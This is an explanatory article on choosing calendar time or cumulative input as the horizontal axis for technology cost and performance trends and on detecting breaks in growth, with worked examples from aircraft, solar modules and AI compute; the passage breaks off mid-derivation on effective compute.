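# Calendar Time or Cumulative Input: Choosing the Horizontal Axis for Technology Trends and Detecting Changes in Growth

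## What a technology trend fit is and why the horizontal axis matters

A technology trend is a regular pattern in how the cost or performance of a technology changes. For example, solar panels get cheaper by a typical percentage each year, computer chips hold more transistors, and AI models score higher on tests. Forecasters describe such a pattern by fitting a line through past measurements and extending it. They also compare new measurements with the line. When several in a row fall on the better side of it, the trend seems to have steepened, and an investor, ministry or laboratory has to judge whether growth has changed and why.

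The answer depends partly on the chart's horizontal axis. Most charts use a time axis, which shows the date. The main alternative is an input axis, which shows the logarithm of what people have put into the technology, measured as units produced, money spent or computation used. A line plotted against the date may bend upward only because spending sped up, in which case the same measurements can still lie on one straight line when plotted against spending.

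### Slope, doubling time and structural break

A trend fit uses a formula with a few adjustable numbers to explain one quantity in terms of another. The analyst picks the numbers that bring the line closest to the measurements, usually by minimizing the sum of the squared vertical distances.

Technology trends are nearly always plotted on a logarithmic vertical scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Suppose a component costs $100 and its price falls by 20% a year, to $80, $64 and then $51.20. The curve flattens on an ordinary scale because the yearly drop shrinks from $20 to $12.80. Each price is 0.8 times the one before, so the points form a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

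The slope of that line is its rise or fall per unit of the horizontal axis. Here the natural logarithm of the price falls by 0.223 a year, so the slope is −0.223. The doubling time of a growing quantity is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the slope. For a falling quantity, the same division without the minus sign gives the halving time, which is about 3.1 years for this component. Doubling times need some care in reading, because a change from two years to one means that annual growth has risen from 41% to 100%.

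A structural break is a lasting change in the level or the slope of a fitted relation, and a regime is the stretch between two breaks. If the component's price drops by half overnight and then resumes its 20% yearly decline, only the level has broken. If the yearly decline goes from 20% to 30% and stays there, the slope has broken. One odd year followed by a return to the old line is not a structural break because the change doesn't last.

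### Moore: progress against the date

The best-known trend on a time axis comes from Gordon Moore, who in 1965 was director of the research laboratories at the chip manufacturer Fairchild Semiconductor. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) estimated the number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each component. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but it also raises the share of chips that fail, so the cost per component is lowest at an intermediate number. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965 and wrote that it had been growing by "roughly a factor of two per year". He saw no reason for that rate to change much for at least ten years, so he expected the number to reach 65,000 by 1975. He also expected the manufacturing cost per component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level within five years.

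Later researchers generalised the idea to any technology whose cost or performance changes by a constant percentage per year. For cost, this Moore-type trend has the formula

cost = A·e^(−mt)

where t is the number of years since the start, A is the cost at the start and m is the yearly fall in the natural logarithm of cost. The percentage fall per year is 1 − e^(−m). Moore's tenfold reduction in five years corresponds to an m of 0.46, or 37% a year. Rates differ enormously between technologies. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, used patent data to estimate yearly performance improvement for 1,757 fields of technology, and their figures run from 1.9% for one class of hair-removal and skin-treatment devices to 228.8% for one class of network software.

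Moore's own trend later broke. In 1975, by then at Intel, he cut his projection from a doubling every year to a doubling every two years, which halved the slope, according to the Computer History Museum's page *1965*. Over ten years, 65,000 components would grow to about 67 million at the old rate but only about 2.1 million at the new one. Moore revised the rate because his newer data contained more microprocessors, which packed components less densely than memory chips did, so part of the slowdown may have come from a change in what he was counting. The number of breaks is also debatable, since *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* places an intermediate doubling time of 18 months between the one-year and two-year rates.

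### Wright: cost against cumulative production

The trend on an input axis is older. T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes" in 1936. He had begun his studies of cost and quantity in 1922, as Colasuonno (1967), in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, notes. Wright found that each doubling of the number of airplanes built went with the same percentage fall in labour per airplane. The Wright-type trend, or experience curve, is

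cost = B·Q^(−w)

where Q is cumulative production (every unit made so far), B is the cost of the first unit and w measures how strongly cost responds. This curve becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, with slope −w.

The exponent is hard to interpret directly, so practitioners convert it to the effect of doubling Q, which multiplies cost by 2^(−w). *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) gives the standard names: 2^(−w) is the progress ratio, and 1 − 2^(−w), the percentage fall per doubling, is the learning rate. A w of 0.322 gives a progress ratio of 80% and a learning rate of 20%, so an "80% curve" and a "20% learning rate" describe the same decline. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, described this classic aircraft curve for business readers: the eighth plane takes 80% as much labour as the fourth, and the hundredth takes 80% as much as the fiftieth.

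Wright measured the average labour per airplane over all airplanes built so far, while many later studies use the cost of the latest unit. In an example from *Cumulative Average Formulation*, a guidance page from the US Government Accountability Office, the first 10 units cost $100 each on average and the average falls by 10% per doubling, so the first 20 units average $90 and the first 40 average $81. The second ten units must then cost $80 each on average, and the next twenty $72. These later batches cost less than the running average, but from there on their cost also falls by 10% with each doubling, so the choice of measure changes the height of the curve much more than its slope.

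Wright's reason for using cumulative production is less obvious than later theory suggests. In *Learning by New Experiences*, a study of a wartime bomber factory, Mishina points out that Wright labelled his horizontal axis simply N, the airplane's place in the production sequence. Airplanes took so long to build, and manufacturers sold so few, that measuring output per month was hardly practical; one of Wright's series ended before the 150th airplane and another before the 40th. The interpretation of N as accumulated experience came later. In *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, Thompson (2012) adds that Wright took care not to call his result a learning curve. Wright's list of causes included more proficient workers, but also fewer changes to disrupt them, set-up time spread over more units, and tooling that allowed less skilled labour.

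Moore and Wright also studied different kinds of progress. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) stresses that Wright studied the manufacture of a fixed airplane design, whereas Moore followed a succession of new designs. Analysts have since applied both formulas to both kinds of progress.

### Sahal's identity

Under a Moore-type trend costs fall whether or not anyone builds anything. Under a Wright-type trend they fall only when someone does. That sounds like an easy difference to test. In 1979 Devendra Sahal, who studied technological change, showed why it usually is not. Let cumulative production grow exponentially at rate g, meaning that its natural logarithm rises by g each year from a starting amount Q₀, and put that into Wright's formula:

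cost = B·Q^(−w)

Q = Q₀·e^(gt)

cost = B·(Q₀·e^(gt))^(−w) = [B·Q₀^(−w)]·e^(−wgt)

Everything in the square brackets is constant, so the last line is a Moore-type trend with A = B·Q₀^(−w) and

m = w·g

A technology that follows Wright's formula exactly will therefore also follow Moore's exactly, as long as g does not change. Conversely, if costs fall steadily over time for reasons unrelated to production, and production happens to grow steadily, plotting cost against cumulative production will show a perfect experience curve with w = m/g.

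The identity holds well in real data. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, fitted both trends to 51 products and technologies. For four of these, the table compares w times g with the m that they estimated from the dates alone. The last column is the standard deviation of yearly growth in cumulative production.

| Technology | w | g | w·g | m | Variation in g |
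| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transistors | 0.849 | 0.582 | 0.494 | 0.498 | 0.122 |
| DRAM (memory chips) | 0.680 | 0.634 | 0.431 | 0.446 | 0.133 |
| Solar modules | 0.380 | 0.318 | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.133 |
| Wind turbines | 0.071 | 0.357 | 0.025 | 0.038 | 0.337 |

For solar modules, cumulative production doubled about every 2.2 years, and price fell 23% with each doubling. That is a fall of 11% a year, the same rate that a fit against calendar time gives. Wind turbines are the exception. Their production grew very unevenly, and the product of w and g is a third less than m, though with only 19 years of data the gap could be noise.

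Cumulative production normally grows at a steady rate. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) examined 62 technologies and found roughly exponential growth in almost every one, though the quality of the fit ranged from very good to rather poor. This is partly because cumulative production is a running total, so one bad year has little effect on a total built up over decades. In the data of Lafond and colleagues, yearly growth in primary aluminium production had a standard deviation of 0.256, compared with 0.040 for growth in cumulative production. So even in an industry with violent booms and slumps, cumulative production can grow smoothly enough to be much like calendar time as a horizontal axis.

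This is also why the two trends tend to forecast about equally well, and why a good fit on either axis is weak evidence about causes. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) describes the Wright-type trend as endogenous innovation, which comes out of production itself, and the Moore-type trend as exogenous innovation, which comes from outside. The difference matters to a government deciding whether to subsidise solar panels, because a subsidy that speeds up production speeds up the fall in costs only if production drives that fall. Otherwise, the subsidy buys more panels and no extra progress. Causation can also run the other way, since cheaper products sell better and falling costs can therefore raise production. Putting both date and cumulative production into one formula does not solve the problem. When Nagy and colleagues tried it, the formula fitted past data well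 but gave large, erratic errors on data not used to fit it.

### When the data can tell the two apart

If cumulative production grows by the same percentage every year, its logarithm is a linear function of the date. Forty years of such data then hold no more information about which variable matters than ten years do. Variation in the growth rate g helps. In Lafond and colleagues' formula for forecast errors, the uncertainty about w shrinks as past growth in cumulative production becomes more variable.

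When a technology has a 20% learning rate (w = 0.322) and its cumulative production grows at g = 0.10, its costs fall by 3.2% a year, and both trends fit. If a surge in demand raises g to 0.30, costs under the Wright-type trend start to fall by 9.2% a year, and after five years they are at 62% of their level at the start of the surge. Under the Moore-type trend, they keep falling by 3.2% a year and are at 85% after five years. However long a technology's cost record is, it can separate the two explanations only if it includes a period in which input growth changed.

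Such periods do not always favour one trend over the other. The bomber factory in Mishina's study, Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle, delivered 5 airplanes of the B-17's production version in September 1941 and 362 in March 1944. Labour per airframe fell from 142,837 hours to 15,316 by August 1944, and a Wright-type fit over the whole programme gives a 27.9% reduction per doubling. Then Boeing cut production to make room for a newer bomber, and by December 1944 labour had risen to 21,357 hours per airframe. Both trends implied a further fall, because time had passed and cumulative production had kept rising. But the monthly rate of output had dropped, after rising along with cumulative production for most of the programme. Nobody could have isolated its effect while the two rose together.

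## How the same change looks on each axis

The Moore-type and Wright-type trends are the two extremes of one formula, in which performance depends on both the date and the input. An analyst can use that formula to calculate how a known change, such as a doubling of input growth, would look on each chart.

### One formula, two slopes

Let y be a measure of performance on which higher is better, such as a test score or the logarithm of cost with its sign reversed. Let t be the date in years, and let x be the base-10 logarithm of the input, so that x rises by 1 whenever the input grows tenfold. Then

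y = a + b·x(t) + c·t

where a sets the starting level. The return on input, b, is the number of points that performance gains from a tenfold increase in input at a fixed date. Input-independent progress, c, is the number of points that it gains per year while the input stays constant. The input grows at the rate g = dx/dt. A g of 0.6 means that the input roughly quadruples every year, since 10^0.6 is 3.98.

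Setting b to zero leaves a Moore-type trend, and setting c to zero leaves a Wright-type trend. Many technologies probably have some of each. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) used the same combination to study American military production in the Second World War. In their version, unit cost falls as a power of cumulative production and also by a constant percentage per year, and taking logarithms gives the formula above. Their examples of progress that belongs in c include knowledge from other industries and general improvements in a country's economic institutions.

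Over one year x rises by g, which adds b·g points, and input-independent progress adds another c. So

slope on the time axis = dy/dt = b·g + c

Sahal's identity, m = w·g, is this formula with c = 0 and natural logarithms. On the input axis, one year moves the latest point g units to the right, so the slope there is the yearly gain divided by g:

slope on the input axis = (dy/dt) / (dx/dt) = (b·g + c) / g = b + c/g

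The slope on the input axis is therefore larger than b whenever c is positive. A tenfold increase in input takes 1/g years, and during those years the technology also gains c points a year for other reasons. The chart cannot separate these gains from the effect of input, so all of the gain looks like a return on input.

### A worked example

If g = 0.6, b = 10 and c = 2, performance rises by 8 points a year, 6 from the growing input and 2 from other sources. A tenfold increase in input takes 20 months. Performance rises by 13.3 points in that time, but only 10 of those points come from the input. The table shows how changing g or c affects both slopes. The last two rows show a separate technology that improves only when its input grows.

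| Situation | g | b | c | Points per year (time axis) | Points per tenfold input (input axis) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.6 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 13.3 |
| Case 1, input surge: g doubles | 1.2 | 10 | 2 | 14 | 11.7 |
| Case 2, independent surge: c rises | 0.6 | 10 | 8 | 14 | 23.3 |
| Case 3, offset: g halves while c rises | 0.3 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 26.7 |
| Input-only technology, before | 0.6 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
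| Input-only technology, after g doubles | 1.2 | 10 | 0 | 12 | 10 |

The input surge and the independent surge look identical on a time axis, where both steepen the line from 8 to 14 points a year. On the input axis, the independent surge makes the line much steeper, whereas the input surge flattens it slightly, because a tenfold increase in input now takes only 10 months and leaves less time for other progress to accumulate. After the input surge, the technology is no worse, since b and c are unchanged, but someone who saw only the input chart could easily conclude that each extra dollar had started to achieve less.

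In the offset case, the trend stays the same on the time axis, but its slope on the input axis doubles. This could happen if a laboratory's spending growth halved just as its researchers found enough improvements to make up the difference. The trend for the input-only technology stays the same on the input axis. When g doubles, the yearly points become twice as far apart along the same straight line.

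Extending the old lines for five years shows how large the errors would be. After the input surge, performance gains 70 points in five years. The old line on the time axis predicted 40, and the one on the input axis predicted 80 because the input grew by six factors of ten. After the independent surge, performance also gains 70 points, but both old lines predicted 40. In the offset case, performance gains 40 points, as the old line on the time axis predicted. The old line on the input axis predicted 20 because the input grew by only one and a half factors of ten.

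The line on the input axis can get steeper even as progress slows. If b stays at 10 and c at 2 while g drops from 0.6 to 0.15, progress slows from 8 points a year to 3.5. But the slope on the input axis rises from 13.3 to 23.3, the same as after the independent surge.

### Why a third plot is necessary

The time axis is the right one for judging whether progress has sped up, because its slope is the rate of progress whatever the cause. Whether the return on input has changed is better judged on the input axis, although the slope there contains c/g as well as b. The choice also depends on the purpose of a forecast. In their study of 51 products and technologies, Lafond and colleagues consider a time trend more convenient than an experience curve, and just as good, for predicting the cost at a given date under business as usual. Experience curves can also predict the effect of a policy, provided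 that production drives cost.

Neither chart is enough to find the cause of a change. A rise from 8 to 14 points a year is compatible with an input surge and with an independent surge, and a rise from 13.3 to 23.3 points per tenfold input is compatible with an independent surge and with a collapse in input growth. The missing piece is a plot of the input itself against time, whose slope is g. The three slopes obey a simple relation:

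slope on the time axis = slope on the input axis × g

With perfect data, any two of the plots would therefore imply the third. But real slopes are noisy, and dividing one by another gives a poor estimate of g. Plotting the input directly also shows when its growth changed, which matters if performance and input changed trend in different years. These are the reasons for the rule of three plots, which is to draw performance against time, performance against input, and input against time before naming a cause.

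If input growth stayed the same through the break, then b or c must have changed. If input growth changed, two conclusions still follow from the formulas, provided neither b nor c is negative. If g rises and the slope on the input axis also rises, b or c must have improved, because a higher g alone can only lower that slope or leave it unchanged. If g falls but progress per year speeds up, b or c must also have improved. Between these two cases, the answer depends on how large b and c are.

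Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer print all three plots for an armoured car, the M-20, which Ford built from May 1943. Monthly output peaked at 400 by September 1943, dropped steeply by the spring of 1944 and never returned to its peak. Labour per car still fell more or less continuously, and it follows a roughly straight line when plotted against cumulative production on logarithmic axes. At Boeing's B-17 factory, by contrast, productivity stopped improving when the company cut output. The B-17 finding did not generalise to the other products in the study, so the armoured car is more representative of the wartime data as a whole.

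### Separating the return on input from other progress

The three plots show whether input growth changed, but they cannot show how much of any remaining change came from b and how much from c. In the independent surge, c rose from 2 to 8, but leaving c at 2 and doubling b to 20 would have produced the same 14 points a year and 23.3 points per tenfold input. As long as g is constant, the data determine only the sum b·g + c, which infinitely many pairs of b and c can produce.

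An even simpler explanation for the offset case is that the input never had any effect, so that b = 0 and c = 8 throughout. Halving g then leaves progress at 8 points a year and doubles the slope on the input axis from 13.3 to 26.7, as in the table. The offset explanation requires c to rise by exactly the amount lost to slower input growth. So when a line on the time axis stays straight through a large change in input growth, the Moore-type explanation is the better default, unless there is separate evidence that the input matters.

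An analyst can estimate b and c if they stay fixed while g varies. In a plot of each year's change in y against the same year's change in x, the points should lie on a line with slope b and intercept c. Steady input growth puts all the points in one small cluster, which lines of almost any slope fit equally well. The input surge gives two clusters, one at (0.6, 8) and the other at (1.2, 14). The line through them has a slope of 10 and an intercept of 2, which are the true values.

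The war was useful to Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer because military output shot up, levelled off and fell again, so cumulative production stopped tracking calendar time. They collected 152 monthly series on labour productivity, early and late unit costs for 523 products, and ten series of contract prices. Experience and the time trend each accounted for roughly half of the fall in costs. The relation between experience and cost differed a lot between products, and peacetime industries may not behave like an economy at war. Still, the result makes both c = 0 and b = 0 look like poor default assumptions.

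Another approach is to hold the technology fixed and vary the input. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) did this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* with two families of AI models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family were trained with nearly the same algorithms but very different amounts of compute (arithmetic operations). The outcome was each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate. They mostly inferred time horizons from scores on other tests. They then plotted the logarithm of time horizon against the logarithm of compute, so the slope within a family is an estimate of b. After allowing each combination of family and test its own level, a single slope for both families explained 91% of the remaining variation. However, the study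 covered only two families, and the lines levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

### When the parameters affect each other

So far we have treated g, b and c as independent, but in practice c may depend on g. Better algorithms account for a large part of input-independent progress in AI, and researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to them. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress and grows at the same rate as training compute, so c becomes proportional to g after a delay of some months.

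If c is proportional to g, doubling g from 0.6 to 1.2 also doubles c from 2 to 4. Progress then rises to 16 points a year, rather than the 14 it would reach if c stayed at 2, and the slope on the input axis stays at 13.3 instead of falling to 11.7. The input surge is therefore invisible on the input axis, as it is for a technology with c = 0. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is contestable. If researchers' labour also contributes to better algorithms, part of c would remain after a slowdown in compute.

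Input growth can also depend on c, because falling costs raise demand. Suppose that demand grows at a rate d for reasons unrelated to price, and that each 1% fall in cost raises purchases by ε%. If production and cumulative production grow at the same rate, and g, b and c now refer to natural logarithms, then

g = d + ε·(b·g + c), which gives g = (d + ε·c) / (1 − ε·b)

If d = 0.10, ε = 1, b = 0.3 and c = 0.03, cumulative production grows at 0.186 a year. If a discovery in another industry doubles c to 0.06, production growth rises to 0.229. The plot of input against time then shows a break, and an analyst might think it caused costs to fall faster, when it is partly a result of the faster fall. During the war, battlefield needs largely determined demand, so ε was close to zero and this feedback was weak.

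### Co-breaking

Econometricians have a formal name for a break that disappears in this way. David Hendry introduced the idea of co-breaking in 1996, and Hendry and Massmann (2006), in *Co-breaking*, define it as the cancellation of location shifts across linear combinations of variables. A location shift is a change in the expected value of a series relative to its initial path. For several series at once, write the shifts at date t as a list of numbers, ρₜ. The series co-break if one fixed set of weights φ, not all zero, satisfies

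φ′ρₜ = 0 at every date t

where φ′ρₜ means multiplying each shift by its weight and adding up the results. With two series, this says that a shift in one is always the same multiple of the shift in the other. Hendry and Massmann apply the same definition to changes in slope, under the name trend co-breaking.

For a technology trend, the combination to look at is performance minus b times the logarithm of the input:

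y − b·x = a + c·t

Input growth g does not appear on the right-hand side, so the slope of this combination stays at c however often g changes. In the input surge, the slope of y rises by 6 and the slope of x by 0.6. Ten times 0.6 is 6, so the two changes cancel and y − 10x keeps rising by 2 points a year. Performance and input therefore co-break, even though the slope on the chart with the input axis falls slightly, from 13.3 to 11.7. With c = 0, the combination is flat and the slope on that chart does not change. In the independent surge, performance breaks but the input does not, so there is no change in the slope of x to cancel the change in the slope of y.

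The offset case also has a counterpart in this theory. Hendry and Massmann distinguish a policy regime shift, which is a change in the process that generates the input, from a structural break, a term they reserve for a change in the causal relation between input and outcome. The two can offset each other exactly, leaving the average outcome unchanged. For example, if c = 0 and g halves from 0.6 to 0.3 while b doubles from 10 to 20, progress stays at 6 points a year, so the line on the time axis remains straight despite two large changes.

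Co-breaking is also easy to find by accident, because some weight will always cancel a single simultaneous break in two series. In the example, a weight of 10 cancelled a rise of 6 in the slope of y during the input surge, but if the rise had been 9, a weight of 15 would have cancelled it equally well. Hendry and Massmann warn of such "spurious" co-breaking when a sample has fewer distinct shifts than series. With two series, the same weight therefore has to cancel at least two distinct shifts. If input growth in the example later settles at 0.9, performance should rise by 11 points a year. A measured rate close to 11 would support b = 10 and c = 2. A rate of 13 would mean that b or c had changed at some point, or that the first estimate was wrong.

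### Bends and kinks

Analysts also change the scale of an axis without changing the variable, for example by plotting the logarithm of cost instead of cost. Such a change usually cannot create a sharp break.

Call a point where the slope jumps a kink, and a gradual change of slope a bend. Replace the horizontal variable t with u = h(t), where h is a smooth function that always rises. The slope on the new axis is

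dy/du = (dy/dt) / h′(t)

Because h is smooth, h′ has the same value just before and just after any date, so the rescaling divides the slopes on both sides by the same number. Equal slopes stay equal, and slopes of 8 and 14 keep their ratio of 1.75, so the rescaling neither creates nor removes a kink. The same is true of a smooth rescaling of the vertical axis, which multiplies both slopes by the same number.

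Over longer stretches h′ changes, so a smooth rescaling can turn a straight line into a curve. A steady percentage fall in cost is straight on a logarithmic scale and curved in dollars, but it has no kink on either. A gentle bend is therefore weaker evidence of a break than a kink, because another reasonable scale might straighten the bend.

An input series can have a kink of its own, and switching from the date to such an input is not a smooth rescaling. The slopes before and after the break are then divided by different values of g:

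ratio of slopes on the input axis = ratio of slopes on the time axis ÷ ratio of input growth rates

Each ratio compares the value after the break with the value before it. For the input-only technology, the result is 2 ÷ 2 = 1, so the kink disappears. In the offset case, the result is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, so a kink appears where the time axis had none. In the input surge, the result is 1.75 ÷ 2 = 0.875, so the upward kink becomes a slight downward one.

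Other kinks come from the way people construct the data. A test score cannot rise above 100%, so a steadily improving system's scores kink when they reach that limit. Joining two data sources that measure the input differently can produce another kink. Cumulative totals instead smooth out changes in growth. Suppose annual production has long grown at 0.10 a year and its growth rate suddenly jumps to 0.30. Cumulative production still grows at 0.10 at that moment, at 0.21 five years later and at 0.27 after ten years. If costs respond to annual production and kink immediately, plotting them against cumulative production will not remove the kink. With only one measurement a year, a bend that takes a few months looks just like a kink.

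## Choosing and measuring the input

An analyst using an input axis has to decide what to count, in which units and from what date. Each decision can shift, blur or remove a break in the trend.

### What each input measures

Annual production is the natural input when current output matters, for example when a busier factory spreads its fixed costs over more units. If output falls, the points on the chart move back to the left. Cumulative production suits explanations based on experience, and it can never fall. Both can be hard to measure. Lafond and colleagues had to measure experience with cars by the distance people had driven, and they left out DNA sequencing because they had no production data for it.

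Cumulative spending is a suitable input for an investor who wants to know how much improvement ten times as much money buys. Adding up dollars from different years requires a deflator, which is a price index used to remove inflation. A general deflator, such as the GDP deflator, converts spending into purchasing power across the whole economy. A specific one, such as an index of computer prices, converts it into the quantity of equipment bought. Suppose a laboratory triples its inflation-adjusted spending on computing every year, while each dollar buys 40% more computation than the year before. The input then grows at g = 0.48 in dollars but at 0.62 in computation. With a return of 10 points per tenfold increase, the difference is about 1.5 points a year. Those points count as input-independent progress if the axis is dollars, but as a result of the input if it is computation. A sudden fall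 in chip prices would therefore look like a break in c on the dollar chart and a break in g on the computation chart.

Researcher effort, measured in people, hours or wages, shows whether ideas are getting harder to find. If a field doubles its staff and progress per year stays the same, each researcher contributes half as much. Headcounts miss changes in skill and tools, though, and adding researcher effort to a model may change the results little if that effort grows slowly, even if it is important to progress. Whitfill and colleagues, whose main model of AI progress has compute as its only input, also tried a version that includes research staff. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than its compute. Halving compute growth cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% in the version with staff, compared with 50% in the main model.

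Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model. It can be used to compare models from different companies and to measure how much a larger training run improves a model. But two runs of the same size can differ in how well they use their compute. Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same body of text, so the largest model had much less text relative to its size than the smallest. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this by calculating the least compute that could have reached the same training loss, which is a model's error in predicting text. With the corrected input, a single slope explained 95% of the variation within the model families, up from 91%.

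A firm's total research compute also includes experiments, trial models and failed runs. It is the right input for judging the return on a whole research programme, but companies rarely publish it. Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's spending from tax filings and data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. To convert dollars into operations, they had to guess which chips the company had used, what they cost and how intensively they ran. One of their calculations assumed that training compute was a tenth of the total. If that share is constant, either measure gives the same slope, because multiplying an input by ten just adds 1 to its base-10 logarithm. If compute for experiments grows faster than compute for training runs, the slopes differ.

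This difference has already led to a disagreement about Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent research organisation METR, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. METR attributed 80% of it to AI. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Doubling labour alone then raises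 progress by 46%, while doubling both inputs doubles it. Counting the extra research compute brings AI's share below 50%. This is compatible with METR's finding about compute, which concerned training runs rather than experiments. Outsiders cannot check the attribution properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### How adding up blurs a break

A cumulative total responds slowly when the growth of its yearly additions changes. To see how slowly, let production grow at rate g₁ until date 0 and at g₂ afterwards, with both rates in natural logarithms. If P₀ is annual production at date 0 and the old growth had lasted a long time, the stock at that date is P₀/g₁. Afterwards it is

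Z(t) = P₀/g₁ + P₀·(e^(g₂t) − 1)/g₂

The growth rate of the stock is current production divided by Z. When production growth doubles, so that g₂ = 2·g₁, this simplifies to

growth rate of Z = g₂·e^(g₂t) / (1 + e^(g₂t))

At date 0 the formula gives g₂/2, which is the old rate, and over time it approaches g₂. The halfway point is three quarters of g₂. The stock reaches it when e^(g₂t) = 3, so the delay is

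t = ln 3 / g₂ ≈ 1.10 / g₂

When production growth changes from g₁ to g₂, the growth rate of the stock takes ln(1 + g₂/g₁)/g₂ years to move halfway to its new value. This delay is about 0.8 years if production quadruples every year after the break (g₂ = 1.386), and 11 years if production growth rises from 0.05 to 0.10. If production levels off, the growth rate of the stock takes 1/g₁ years to halve, which is ten years for an industry that had been growing at 0.10.

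The blurring also leads to wrong dates. If an analyst fits one straight line to the logarithm of the stock long before the break and another long after it, the lines cross at t = ln 2 / g₁. This is one doubling time of the old production after the true break, which is one year late in the fast case and 14 years late in the slow one. Annual production has its kink at the right date, so it is worth plotting even when cumulative production explains costs better.

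Random variation shrinks in the same way. Lafond and colleagues derived an approximate formula for production that grows at an average rate g with random yearly changes:

variance of growth in cumulative production ≈ variance of growth in production × tanh(g/2)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which is close to g/2 for small g and never exceeds 1. At g = 0.05, only 16% of the standard deviation survives. When production grows fourfold a year, 77% does. For memory chips, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.139, and the measured value is 0.133. It does less well for solar modules, where it predicts 0.080 and the measured value is again 0.133.

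A cumulative axis is therefore much more informative in a fast-growing field. But a delay of 0.8 years still matters in AI, where a suspected new regime may be only a year old.

### The unknown starting stock

Production records often start long after production does. Adding up only the recorded units understates early cumulative production, which stretches the early part of a logarithmic axis.

Leaving out production from before records began can make a learning curve appear to steepen even when nothing about the technology has changed. Suppose that output has grown by 10% a year for decades, that costs fall by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and that the industry makes 100 units in the first recorded year. It had already made about 1,000 units before then. In the second recorded year, the true total rises by 10%, from 1,100 to 1,210, and costs fall by 3%. An analyst who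 starts counting from zero sees the total more than double, from 100 to 210, so the same fall in cost implies a learning rate of less than 3%. Twenty years later, the missing units are a smaller share of the total, and the apparent learning rate has risen to 17%.

Lafond and colleagues estimate the missing stock by assuming that production had always grown at its average rate over the recorded years. The starting stock is then

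Z₀ = Q₀ / g

where Q₀ is production in the first recorded year and g is the yearly percentage growth, written as a fraction. In the example, 100/0.10 gives the correct 1,000 units.

The correction becomes very large when production grows slowly. Milk production in Lafond and colleagues' data grew by only 0.8% a year, so the formula gives it a starting stock of about 125 years' output. Cumulative production would then take about a century to double, longer than the 78 years of data. The fitted exponent of 2.59 would mean an improvement of 83% per doubling, but cumulative production did not double in that period. Electric ranges had zero production growth, which would have required dividing by zero in the formula, so they dropped that product.

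A break in growth within the record also distorts the estimate of the starting stock. If growth was 0.05 in the first half of the period and 0.10 in the second, the average is about 0.075. The formula then gives a starting stock of about 13 years' output instead of the correct 20, and this error alone bends the early part of the curve. Using only the growth rate from before the suspected break avoids the error.

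### Lags and stalls

Inputs take time to produce results. A company that buys chips must install them, run experiments and train a model before anyone can test the result. Lafond and colleagues built in a delay of about a year by leaving each year's production out of that year's stock. Whitfill and colleagues assumed no delay in their theory, though they noted that there must be one in reality.

A constant lag does not affect the slope while growth is steady, but it does when growth changes. If the technology with b = 10 and c = 2, whose input growth doubles from 0.6 to 1.2, responds to the input one year late, performance still rises by 8 points in the first year after the surge, while the input grows by 1.2 units. The slope on the input axis therefore drops from 13.3 to 6.7 points per tenfold increase, then recovers to 11.7. Someone looking at the chart during that year could conclude that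 the return on input had fallen sharply.

Shifting the input series by the length of the lag removes the false dip. The length should come from separate evidence, such as how long construction or training takes, because picking the lag that produces the straightest line could also remove a real break.

A slowdown in input growth steepens the line on an input axis, and a stall is the extreme case. If input growth drops from 0.6 to 0.05 with b and c unchanged, the next five years take up only a quarter of a unit, as much as five months did before, and the slope rises to 50 points per tenfold increase. Most of that rise is five years of input-independent progress compressed into a narrow strip, though it looks like a major breakthrough. This happens in practice. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Funk and Magee, who found significant improvements in technologies that had accumulated little production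 experience. An input axis is a poor choice for such periods, and labelling some points with their dates makes the problem easy to spot.

### Why effective compute is circular

Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Many AI researchers account for this by using effective compute, which is actual compute times an algorithmic multiplier. If later algorithms need a tenth of the compute for the same result, their multiplier is 10. But researchers usually infer the multiplier from performance, which is also on the vertical axis, so the two axes aren't measured independently.

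Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide a clear example of how such an estimate works. They combined scores from 38 tests into a single capability score for each of 179 models. Like Whitfill and colleagues, they estimated the return on compute, b, by comparing models of different sizes within a family, in this case three generations of Meta's Llama. They then calculated the algorithmic quality of every model as the part of its score that compute did not explain:

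q = y − b·x

Finally, they measured how fast q rose among the leading models. This is a reasonable way to estimate algorithmic progress. But suppose an analyst turns each model's q into a multiplier and plots capability against effective compute. The logarithm of effective compute is

x + q/b = x + (y − b·x)/b = y/b

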